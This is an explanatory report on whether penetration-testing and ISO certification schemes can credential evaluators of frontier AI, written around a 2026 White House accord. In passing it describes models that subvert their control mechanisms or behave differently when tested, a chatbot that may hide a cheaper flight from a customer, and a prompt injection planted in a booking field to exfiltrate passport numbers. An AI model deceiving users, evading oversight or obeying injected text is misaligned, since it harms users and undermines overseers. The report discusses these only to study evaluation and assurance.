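# Can existing security certification schemes credential people who test frontier AI?

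## What frontier AI evaluators do and what a credential says

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluators are the people and organisations that test what such models can do or tend to do, especially whether a model could help someone cause severe harm or might act against its developers' intentions. The companies that build frontier models do much of this testing themselves. During 2026, politicians and the companies both called for outsiders to do more of it, but there is no agreed credential to show which outsiders are competent. A credential is a formal statement that a person or organisation is fit for a kind of work.

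This became a practical problem on 3 December 2026, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026) gives the rest of the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls, which are measures to prevent or detect problems. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that intends to comply therefore has four weeks to choose an auditor, which raises the questions of whom it should choose and how anyone outside the company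 would know whether it chose well.

### What the White House accord asks of outsiders

The dates implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord covers existing models. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but the December list names SpaceX instead.

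webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits". It will run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will give an internal team the power to check that those controls work. It will partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". And a committee of independent directors will receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes what they find.

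The clause on outsiders covers the company's controls. It does not require anyone to test a model or certify that it is safe. But those controls include the company's own monitoring of what its models can do, and it is hard to see how an outsider could judge that monitoring without knowing how to test a model. Suppose a company's internal tests suggest that its model gives no useful help with making a pathogen. A careful outsider with no technical background could confirm that staff ran the tests on schedule, filed the results and told the board, even if the tests were too weak to catch a dangerous model.

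The December statement makes the job even less clear. Each company promised to set up its own team and, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The wording no longer mentions an evaluator, and on one reading the auditor must now monitor the models themselves, which is a different and much larger task than checking controls. (Stan takes the phrase about monitoring to describe only the internal team.) The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies hire their auditors a month before the standards for controls are due. These are internal standards, so an auditor may have to assess a company against criteria that the company wrote after hiring the auditor.

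Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a column for Fortune, complains that the accord leaves open who qualifies to make the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors and, "where appropriate", accreditation. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain if these remedies are adopted. Still, the omission is easy to confirm, because the published wording applies "independent" to both the assessor and the assessment without defining it.

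There is also no regulator to supply the missing definitions. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because of their complexity. That difficulty is also why the choice of assessor matters.

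Some companies have already chosen outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord and announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, along with work by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent and to have expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. OpenAI presents these agreements as meeting its accord commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but argues that the agreements fall short of an earlier, stronger pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the access that employees have.

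METR is thus an "evaluator" at one company and an "assessor" at another, and may count at both as the White House's "external auditor". These groups have track records, and the companies had worked with some of them before. That may be enough for a handful of well-known organisations, but it is little help in judging a newcomer, or when a company wants to hire a less demanding firm and say it has kept its promise. More than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators with "deep relevant technical expertise" and ruling out any payment that depends on the findings. Someone reading a contract can check the payment terms, but needs some idea of what the work involves to check the expertise.

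### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a company asks an evaluator whether its new model could help a small criminal gang take over a hospital's computer network.

The evaluator first defines the threat by writing down who the attackers are, what they already know how to do, and how much help would change their chances of success. A gang with ordinary skills and a foreign intelligence service call for different tests, because the intelligence service would already know things that would greatly improve the gang's chances.

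The evaluator then builds the test. Nobody can try the model on a real hospital, so the evaluator creates a stand-in, such as a simulated network of thirty machines with the kinds of weakness found in hospitals, and defines success as reaching the patient records. The stand-in never exactly matches a real hospital. It is easier to attack if no defenders are watching for intruders, but it may be harder if it lacks the forgotten old server that large organisations seem to have.

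Then the evaluator has to get the model to show the most it can do, a step called elicitation. This means giving the model a command line and suitable software, rewriting the instructions, allowing it more computation, and perhaps asking the company for a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Elicitation matters because a failure is harder to interpret than a success. A model that reaches the patient records can do the task, but if it doesn't reach them, either it lacks the ability or the evaluator failed to bring it out, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score alone.

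Scoring often takes judgment. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of twenty on average, and attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all $n$ attempts is $0.95^n$. A twenty-run test would therefore record no successes about 36% of the time, while a gang that could run the same model fifty times would have about a 92% chance of getting in at least once. The evaluator also has to read the records of the runs, because some failures come from a broken tool and some successes from a flaw in the simulation that real hospitals don't have.

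Last, the evaluator writes a report. A usable report states the model version, the evaluator's access and computing budget, the number of runs, and whatever the evaluator could not test. Companies may prefer to keep some of this private. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this agreement an essential part of their arrangement.

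### Testing a model and auditing a company

The hospital example is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give serious help with severe harm. A misalignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. In the Apollo Research pilot, which is a misalignment evaluation, six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the mechanisms that keep them under control. They will ask whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

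The two tests have similar steps on paper but require different skills. The hospital test measures what the model could do for a determined attacker, so the evaluator can push it as hard as possible. If the evaluator pushes a model towards sabotage and it complies, the result shows much less about what it would do when left alone. The sabotage test also has no target as clear as a set of patient records, so someone has to decide whether an odd action was subversion, a mistake, or a reasonable reading of a bad instruction. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

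Both kinds of evaluator study a model, whereas an auditor checks an organisation's claims, practices or records against stated criteria. At the company in the example, an auditor might ask whether staff ran the hospital test before release, whether someone with authority to delay the release read the result, and whether the company then followed its own policy. A good auditor could answer these questions without being able to build the test, and the person who built it may never have examined an approval record. Desai similarly argues that a thorough assessment needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background alone qualifies someone to judge everything.

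In practice, the jobs of testing models and auditing companies overlap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only the finished model shortly before release. It says some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and many depend as much on the surrounding procedures as on the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An evaluator who accepts this argument ends up examining the company too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review that also combines the two jobs. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, to learn how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This resembles an audit because it examines the company's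 work, but only someone who could run such evaluations could do it properly.

### Certification, accreditation, attestation and licence

Four words come up constantly in discussions of who should do this work, and people use them loosely.

Certification is a third party's statement that a person, product, process or management system meets a standard. (A management system is the set of policies, roles, reviews and records by which an organisation runs some part of its work.) Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify. When a laboratory tests a kettle and a certifier approves it, an accreditation body may have checked the laboratory and the certifier, but not the kettle. Usage varies, and CREST, a membership body for firms that test computer security, calls its own approval of those firms accreditation.

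An attestation is an independent accountant's opinion on a subject measured against stated criteria. The best-known example in technology is SOC 2, a type of report on how a service company protects its customers' data. One recent offering pairs SOC 2 with technical tests of AI agents. An attestation covers only a defined scope, and a reader who skips the scope can easily think it covers more.

A licence is permission from a public authority to do work that would be unlawful without it. The other three need no legal basis, though a law or a large customer may require them. Because the accord creates no regulatory requirements, it creates no licence to evaluate frontier models.

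### Five things a credential can be about

Whatever its name, a credential has an object, and mistakes about the object are probably more common than mistakes about the name.

| Object | Everyday example | What the issuer looked at | Nearest counterpart in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A driving licence | How one driver handled a car on the day of the test | Someone who designs and runs evaluations |
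| A firm | An accredited laboratory that tests drinking water | The laboratory's methods, equipment and staff | An organisation such as METR or Apollo Research |
| A management system | A furniture factory's certificate for quality management | How the factory sets aims, keeps records and corrects faults | A developer's policies and reviews for AI risk |
| A set of controls | A SOC 2 report on a payroll company | The measures that protect employees' bank details | The monitoring and access limits around a model |
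| A product | A child's car seat with a safety approval | How sample seats held up in crash tests | The model itself |

Nobody takes a driving licence as evidence about the car's brakes, but people more easily misread credentials for less familiar things. A buyer who reads that an AI company holds a certificate may suppose that somebody examined the model, when the certifier examined the company's procedures. A furniture factory can likewise have excellent records and still make an ugly or fragile chair, if that is the chair it set out to make. A water laboratory's accreditation covers the firm, so a customer still has to trust that the firm sent someone competent to take a particular sample.

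Any scheme that might serve the companies now hiring auditors raises two questions: whether it can certify a model's behaviour, so that readers can rely on a statement about what the model will or won't do, and whether it can certify a person's ability to measure that behaviour. The answers may well differ. Medical boards license doctors to examine patients, and patients rely on those licences, but no board will certify that a patient will stay healthy until next year. A trustworthy certificate for a model would still require someone able to measure its behaviour, so it is hard to see how a scheme could certify models well without some way to certify the people who test them. A tester's credential may also go out of date quickly. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and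 someone who passed an examination on last year's models may not know how to test current ones.

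## Penetration-tester accreditation and its extension to AI systems

Organizations that hire computer-security firms to try to break into their systems have had a similar problem for years, because few of them could tell a thorough attempt from a lazy one. The industry responded with exams for testers and approvals for firms, and in 2026 CREST began to extend its approvals to AI. These schemes are worth studying because in some of the exams, candidates do the actual work under supervision, on a system that the examiner understands completely.

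The usual name for this work is penetration testing. A penetration tester attacks a system with the owner's permission, using "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", in the words of NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*. (The NCSC, or National Cyber Security Centre, is part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ.)

Suppose a town council asks a penetration tester to find out whether a stranger could steal the bank details of people who pay parking fines on its website. They first agree which machines the tester is allowed to attack and what sort of attacker to imitate. The tester then lists those machines and the services running on them, looks for weaknesses, and tries to exploit one. For example, the payment form might pass whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so that a carefully written entry makes the database return other people's records. The tester may use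 that access to reach other machines, and finally writes the council a report on what to fix.

If the tester gets in, the council knows its defences can be breached. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, as in the hospital test, because the tester may have missed a weakness, so the tester's skill matters a good deal.

### Exams for people and approvals for firms

Exams for individuals are meant to check that the tester is good at the job. Approving firms is meant to assure customers that the firm will plan the test properly, keep the results safe and send someone qualified.

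CREST does both. Its exams come in three levels, and Cobalt, a penetration-testing company, lists the experience that CREST recommends but doesn't require for each. The upper two levels correspond to roles in CHECK, the scheme under which the NCSC approves firms to test the systems of British public bodies and critical national infrastructure. People in those roles also need a title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body.

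| CREST level | Recommended experience | CHECK role | Council title for that role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | 2,500 hours | None | None |
| Registered | 6,000 hours | Team member | Practitioner |
| Certified | 10,000 hours | Team leader | Principal or Chartered |

The names can mislead buyers. A Council "Practitioner" has passed CREST's Registered exam or an equivalent, so CREST's own Practitioner exam is not enough. "Principal" is also confusing, because the UK Government Security job profile *Security (Penetration) Testing Principal* calls for the Chartered title.

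A professional title is meant to certify more than an exam does. CREST acknowledges that passing its exams "merely demonstrates technical competence". The NCSC treats those exams as covering most of the technical requirements for a title, and CREST explains that the non-technical requirements are assessed separately. Pen Test Partners' *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* lists professionalism, ethical conduct and a commitment to keep learning among the non-technical requirements.

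CREST accreditation for firms involves a review of their services, security, staff competence and governance, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*. Firms must resubmit their policies and procedures every year, and CREST's *Company Complaints Handing Process* allows CREST to reassess them fully every three years. CREST says it has found all of these policies fit for purpose, but its *Code of Ethics* (2022) disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of firms' claims on their application forms. A buyer should probably treat accreditation as evidence that a firm has sensible procedures, and look elsewhere for evidence about the particular tester.

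### The OSCP+ exam

The best-documented exam is for the OSCP, a certificate from the training company OffSec that competes with CREST's. Since November 2024, candidates who pass have earned both the OSCP and a newer version, the OSCP+.

OffSec sets no prerequisites for the exam, which cost $1,699 for two attempts when bought on its own at the relaunch. The candidate connects to a private network of six machines and has 23 hours and 45 minutes, including time to sleep, to break into them. Three machines are independent and worth 20 points each, 10 for getting in and 10 for then gaining an administrator's powers (privilege escalation). The other three form a network under Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts across an organisation, and are worth 40 points in total. The candidate starts on that network with a username and password, as if they had already been stolen.

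The pass mark is 70 out of 100. Full control of the three stand-alone machines earns only 60, so every candidate must also earn points on the Active Directory network. But a candidate who takes over the whole network can pass with only ordinary user access to each of the other machines. Two people with the same certificate may therefore have different strengths.

Each machine contains at least one proof file, a short text file that the candidate can read only after breaking in. The candidate submits the file's contents and a screenshot showing the file and the machine's network address. The candidate then has another 24 hours to write a report, which must be detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat the attack step by step. Poor documentation can reduce the score for a machine to zero even if the break-in succeeded. OffSec supervises every exam and forbids mass vulnerability scanners,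 automatic exploitation tools and AI chatbots.

The OSCP+ expires after three years unless the holder passes a recertification exam, passes another qualifying OffSec exam or completes a continuing education programme. OffSec says the plain OSCP never expires, even for people who let the OSCP+ lapse, so an employer who sees "OSCP" on a CV needs to ask when the person earned it.

Candidates can dispute a score or lodge an appeal using forms in OffSec's *OSCP+ Candidate Handbook*. According to OffSec's *What happens if someone is found to be cheating*, OffSec suspends a candidate's account while it investigates suspected cheating. It may then withhold the certificate, revoke earlier ones and ban the person for life. CREST also has a procedure for misconduct on the job. Under its *Complaints Process Individual* (2026), everyone who holds or seeks a CREST qualification signs a code of conduct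 on business practice and ethics, which CREST can enforce.

### How the NCSC approves a firm

A firm applying to CHECK needs at least one person qualified to lead tests and two recent test reports written by a proposed leader, according to *Becoming a CHECK Provider* by The Cyber Scheme, another body that certifies testers. The firm's systems for customer data must also have Cyber Essentials Plus, a certificate of basic computer security, and its testers must hold government security clearance. The NCSC opens applications only periodically.

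NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets the rules for approved firms. Version 1.1, from November 2024, replaced a requirement for approved exams with one for the Council's titles. Title holders must still pass a recognised technical exam every three years, according to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*, and the Council expects 75 hours of professional development over the same period. The lead tester's exam must also match the job, so someone who qualified only on web applications can't lead a test of an organisation's internal network.

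Much of the standard concerns how firms test. If a customer asks for a test that the firm knows is unsuitable, the firm must say so and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the firm must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. The firm must try each threat in the agreed scope against each major component. It may use automated scanners, but a report that relies heavily on their output without interpreting it fails the standard. The report must also state any restrictions the customer imposed and any changes to the scope during the test. AI evaluators could adopt these reporting rules almost unchanged, since a company can weaken an evaluation much as a customer can weaken a penetration test, by asking for it too late or limiting what the evaluator can access.

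The NCSC decides whether a firm meets the standard when it joins, without using a pass mark. Afterwards, the firm must submit an annual report, carry out CHECK tests regularly and make sure that its team leaders attend at least two NCSC events a year. The NCSC also samples firms' work at random, which it can do because firms must send it their reports on all systems below the SECRET classification. Customers have to agree in their contracts to their reports being shared.

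This sampling may be the part of CHECK most worth copying, because a sampled report shows the work a paying customer received, while an exam shows how someone performed on one day with a certificate at stake. However, someone reading a report can notice a muddled method or a badly explained finding, but will struggle to notice a flaw the tester overlooked. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) also makes clear that the results stay between the NCSC and the firm, so a buyer can't find out which of two approved firms did better.

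Customers may send complaints or praise directly to the NCSC. The standard contains no scale of penalties, though each firm also signs a separate agreement with the NCSC, and the buyer's guide says that background checks can lead to exclusion. CREST's procedure is easier for outsiders to follow. CREST's *Complaints Process Company* (2022) requires an accredited firm to give every client its complaints process and to supply CREST with whatever it needs to investigate on a client's behalf. Penalties can include expulsion. The exam bodies can also act against individuals, and The Cyber Scheme reserves the right, in its *Complaints and Appeals*, to tell the NCSC when it suspends or removes someone's certification.

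In the buyer's guide, the NCSC warns critical infrastructure customers who use specialist equipment, such as the computers that control industrial machinery, that it has "not assessed any CHECK Company's ability to research and analyse such technologies". It tells them to verify a firm's claims themselves. Nobody should assume that CHECK approval covers frontier models when it doesn't cover industrial control systems.

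### Why a hidden file makes a good exam

A sample question for CREST's Registered exam gives a machine's network address and asks the candidate to break in and find a file with "trophy" or "secret" in its name. The answer, "trophy-12345", is worth five marks. The examiner doesn't have to judge the candidate's technique, because it is very hard to produce that string without having read the file.

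The design also makes failure informative. In the parking-fines test, nobody knew whether the website had a flaw, so an empty report could not show whether the tester had missed one. An examiner who has built a machine with a flaw knows there is something to find, so if the candidate finds nothing, the fault lies with the candidate (or perhaps with the time limit). This is a large advantage over judging testers by their real work, where a tester who misses a flaw submits the same report as one who examines a sound system.

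CREST divides the exam's 160 marks into 100 for infrastructure and 60 for web applications, and requires at least 60% in each part. A candidate who scores 100 on infrastructure and 35 on web applications fails with 84% overall, while one who scores 60 and 36 passes with 60%. The rule makes sense if customers will assume that a holder can do both kinds of work. Designers of an exam for AI evaluators would similarly have to decide whether great skill at building tests should make up for weakness at interpreting them.

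CREST's Registered exam lasts two and a half hours and covers known types of vulnerability in common systems, so it can't show much about a candidate's ability to find an entirely new type. A more important gap for AI is that every machine in the OSCP+ exam can be broken into, so candidates never have to decide how much searching would justify calling a machine secure. Penetration testers can partly avoid this problem by reporting what they tried and what they found. But an evaluator whose report will help a company decide whether to release a model has to say how much confidence a lack of findings justifies.

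A trophy value also proves only that somebody broke in, not necessarily the candidate. According to OffSec's *Cheating Attempts and the OSCP*, the most common way to cheat is to buy the answers from another person, and some people claim to hold the certificate without taking the exam. False claims are easy to catch because OffSec verifies certificates for anyone who asks and issues digital badges. Bought answers are harder to catch because they are genuine answers to the exam questions. OffSec relies partly on tips from its users. It may also revoke a past candidate's certificate if someone else uses that person's notes, however long ago the candidate passed, which gives past candidates a reason to guard their notes. CREST's *Assessors Panel* (2022) likewise restricts what candidates may keep or pass on from its top-level exams.

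An exam machine takes effort to build and loses its value once candidates know its flaws. An examining body can either replace its machines often, which is expensive, or reuse them and spend the money on catching cheats.

OffSec's ban on chatbots is part of the same effort, because OffSec counts asking a chatbot as getting help from a third party and sharing exam material. But the ban makes the exam less like the job. CREST's research found that 69% of penetration-testing providers already use AI, so many people who qualify without it will then use it at work.

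### CREST's two AI accreditations

CREST launched two accreditations for firms in 2026. AI-Enabled Penetration Testing covers how a firm uses AI to test ordinary computer systems, and Security Testing of AI covers whether a firm can test systems that contain AI.

Simpson (2026) announced the AI-Enabled scheme for CREST on 28 July. One part covers how a firm governs its use of AI in general, and the other covers its use of AI within penetration tests. CREST says the testing part aims for firms to use AI in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". More than fifty members had started the process by the launch, and ten firms had the accreditation by early September. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* explains that the module is optional, so lacking it does not mean that a CREST firm has failed an assessment. Compare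 the Cloud's *CREST introduces first independent AI standards for accredited cybersecurity providers* reports that the new requirements come with formal compliance and disciplinary processes, unlike the voluntary charter that CREST published in June.

*AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a later CREST survey of 26 firms that do threat-led testing, in which testers imitate particular attackers. About 81% had moved beyond experimenting with AI, but none of the eleven regulated providers that answered a question about autonomous testing let AI carry out tests by itself. 92% of respondents thought that testers must get a client's explicit agreement before sending the client's information to an outside AI service. Supervision can also distort a test, because waiting for a person to approve each of the AI's moves slows the simulated attack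 and may make the client's defenders look quicker than they are. CREST recommends recording such changes and considering how they affect the conclusions.

All of this concerns how a firm works, so a firm could supervise its AI tools well and earn the accreditation without knowing how to attack a customer's chatbot.

Security Testing of AI followed on 25 August. A firm must hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) gives the fullest account of the scope, which covers generative AI and systems built on large language models. CREST wants testers to examine the model and everything attached to it, including applications, prompts and system instructions, retrieval mechanisms (which fetch documents for the model to read), data sources, memory, tools, plugins, the interfaces between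 programs, orchestration layers (which coordinate the parts) and any downstream systems that the model's output affects.

This scope makes sense for a company that has bought a model and built a product around it, because the company can't retrain the model but can limit which customers' files it can read. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* points out that conventional penetration testers may never have encountered some of the weaknesses in this scope.

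CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, methods, tools, governance, quality controls and ways of identifying AI-specific risks, along with the competence of its practitioners. The firm must also show the evidence for its conclusions, a requirement that IoT Insider also highlights. Accounts of the launch do not mention a required exam or minimum AI experience for practitioners. CREST may therefore judge competence mainly from the firm's own training records and sample work, which would be weaker evidence than a supervised exam.

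None of these accounts mentions dangerous capabilities or misalignment. The items on Tarre's list are places where an attacker might get in or do damage. A security tester assumes there is an attacker and examines what the system's weaknesses would let that attacker do. A dangerous-capability evaluation concerns attacks on somebody else, and a misalignment evaluation may involve no attacker.

### Exams in attacking AI

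Individuals can now also sit exams in AI security. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) compares the main ones. CompTIA, a large certification body, launched SecAI+ in February 2026 for people who secure AI systems or use AI in security work. The exam has up to 60 questions in 60 minutes. GIAC, another certification body, has several exams that include hands-on tasks. Korinchak recommends its Offensive AI Analyst exam to penetration testers and red teamers, who attack systems on behalf of their owners. That exam has 56 questions in two hours and a pass mark of 67%.

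The exam allows two hours for 56 questions, or about two minutes each. Even if the questions are good, a candidate can't spend an afternoon on a false lead and then recover, as an OSCP+ candidate can and most people doing real tests must.

GIAC's AI Penetration Tester exam is the closest match to CREST's new accreditation. It is for people who test language-model applications, systems that retrieve documents, and agents. The exam goes on general sale on 9 February 2027, and as of November GIAC had not published its format. Companies that must hire an auditor by the end of December will therefore find few, if any, candidates who have passed it.

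Korinchak sorts these certificates by whether the holder defends AI systems, attacks them, automates work with them or governs their use. These categories cover most jobs in a security department, but they don't include measuring what a model can do or tends to do.

### How far the credentials reach

A travel company might have a chatbot that answers customers' questions and can read their bookings. One risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. For example, an attacker could use the "special requests" box of a booking to tell the chatbot to send other passengers' passport numbers to a certain address.

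Finding this flaw clearly falls within Security Testing of AI, because the tester has to understand how the chatbot fetches bookings, what else it can open and where it can send messages, all of which are on CREST's list. The hidden-file exam is also easy to adapt. An examiner could put a made-up passport number in one booking and see whether the candidate can get the chatbot to reveal it.

Even here, a tester trained on ordinary machines would need to learn to repeat each attack. The same attack usually works every time on a badly configured server, but a model may respond differently to the same prompt. As with the hospital test, a few failed attempts are weak evidence that an attacker who can keep trying would also fail, so a buyer might reasonably ask an accredited firm how many times it repeats each attack.

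A good penetration tester would be very useful to people measuring how well a model can hack. One way to measure this is with a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The test resembles an OSCP+ exam with the model as the candidate. On 2 December 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range yet built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Someone running such a test needs to build a network with realistic weaknesses, then read the logs to tell a real break-in from one that succeeded only by an accident of the simulation.

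Someone who tests a model's hacking ability is acting as an examiner, and passing an exam doesn't show that someone can set one. Exam bodies themselves distinguish between the two roles. The Cyber Scheme, for instance, has a separate complaints policy for its assessors. The OSCP+ doesn't require candidates to decide how many runs a model should get, or to work out whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because it had the wrong tools. It also bans candidates from using chatbots, so they can't demonstrate skill at elicitation, which is a large part of measuring a model's hacking ability.

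Staff at a firm with CREST's AI-Enabled accreditation may be good at elicitation, because they direct AI tools every day. CREST assesses whether they keep those tools under control, so the accreditation is not evidence of their skill at elicitation, though it gives a buyer a reason to ask about it.

Penetration-testing credentials are least useful for judging whether a model deceives its users. Suppose a customer asks the travel chatbot for the cheapest flight, and it recommends one for £310 although its search results included another for £240. It may have misread the results, followed the travel company's instructions to favour certain airlines, or concealed the cheaper flight because training had rewarded it for selling expensive tickets. A penetration tester could find out whether an outsider had tampered with the instructions. If nobody had, the tester's methods would not help with the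 harder task of explaining the recommendation, because the chatbot could mislead people even if every security control worked properly.

This job also has no equivalent of a trophy file to prove that a candidate succeeded, because a misleading answer may be a mistake rather than deception, and a model may behave well when it suspects a test. Examiners could partly solve this problem by training a model to have a hidden habit for candidates to find, but none of the security exams described here does so.

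Penetration testers could still help with a related task. A standard CHECK test of insider threats includes attempts to defeat an organisation's auditing and detection systems. An AI company that promises to monitor its models could hire an accredited firm to see whether an intruder or employee could disable or evade the monitoring. This would be a fair test of one of the controls in the White House accord, and existing credentials are a reasonable guide to who can carry it out. The firm would need other expertise to judge whether the monitoring would recognise deception.

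## ISO certification of management systems

CREST and OffSec assess people who test computer systems, or the firms that employ them, while ISO certificates cover how a company runs part of its own business. ISO auditors mostly interview staff and read records, and they can finish an audit without testing a model. Several frontier developers already hold an ISO certificate for managing AI, and a developer that has to name an external auditor by the end of December might be tempted to cite it.

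### What ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 require

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its sister body, the IEC, jointly publish ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI and was published in December 2023. A company that sells doctors' surgeries a chatbot for answering patients' messages might want both. ISO 27001 would require it to manage the risk that someone steals the messages, and ISO 42001 would require it to manage the risk that the chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait before seeking help.

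The two standards have much the same steps. The company first sets the scope, the part of its business that the management system covers. URM Consulting's *Auditing ISO 42001* explains that a scope statement under the AI standard concentrates on AI systems, though it can also include locations and teams. The company then works out what could go wrong, how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do. ISO 42001 also requires an assessment of the effects on people outside the company, such as the patient with chest pain.

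Next, the company chooses its controls. ISO 27001 has an annex listing 93 to consider, and ISO 42001 has one listing 38, on subjects such as data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. The company can leave some out, but it must explain why in a document called the statement of applicability. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says that the AI standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The chatbot company might decide that a nurse must approve every reply to a message that mentions pain. Its managers then have to approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

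The company then has to check that it keeps to the plan. Staff carry out internal audits, and senior managers regularly review the results. A failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity, and the company has to correct it, look for the cause and see whether the correction worked.

### Who checks the company, and who checks the checker

ISO writes standards, but the policy research centre CEPA notes that it does not inspect companies or award certificates. Private certification bodies do that, and national accreditation bodies approve the certification bodies. Anthropic got its ISO 42001 certificate from Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman also certifies Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, Schellman's certificates are valid in every country with a member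 in the International Accreditation Forum, because ANAB is a member.

An accreditation body examines the certifier. In India this body is NABCB, and its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a checklist on which a certifier must show how it meets each requirement. The requirements come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to everyone who certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. For example, a certifier can't advise its clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits, and the people who audit a client can't also decide whether to certify it.

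Accreditation for AI certificates is still new. CEPA reports that the United Kingdom's accreditation body approved BSI as its first certifier for ISO 42001 in January 2026. By March, BSI also had approval from the American and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026).

### One certification cycle

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the chatbot company's documents, including its AI policy and risk assessment, to learn how the management system should work and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. They might notice that nobody has considered patients who write in Polish, which the company could then fix before stage 2.

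In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They might interview the nurse, watch her handle a few messages, and pick twenty old replies about pain to see whether she approved them. Auditors can look at only a sample, and their report has to say so. If 5% of replies had gone out unapproved, a random sample of twenty would include none of them about 36% of the time.

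If the auditors find an unapproved reply, they record a nonconformity, naming the requirement and the evidence. They must not suggest the cause or a solution. For a major nonconformity, the certifier has to verify the correction before it grants the certificate, and it must repeat stage 2 if it can't verify this within six months. For a minor one, it only needs to accept the company's plan to correct it.

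The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year before renewal, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. These audits can be smaller than a full audit, but they must cover complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. AWS announced its certification in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The auditors examine the whole system again before the certificate expires.

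A frontier AI developer may release several models in the year between visits. It has to tell its certifier promptly about anything that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard. NABCB's checklist gives examples such as a new owner, different key staff or a major change to the system. A new model isn't among them, so a developer could reasonably think that a routine release needs no notice.

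A certifier must suspend a certificate if the management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company hasn't solved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. Schellman lets buyers look up the status of its certificates in a public directory.

### What an auditor has to know about AI

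ISO 17021-1 lets each certifier define the knowledge and skills its auditors need, but it requires a competent person to watch a new auditor conduct an audit and to observe each auditor again from time to time. Observing an audit is closer to the real job than many written exams. But the audited company has no deliberately planted faults, unlike OffSec's exam machines, so the observer may not know what the auditor missed.

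ISO (2025) published the first edition of ISO 42006 in July 2025. It requires each auditor to have:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year "related to AI systems"
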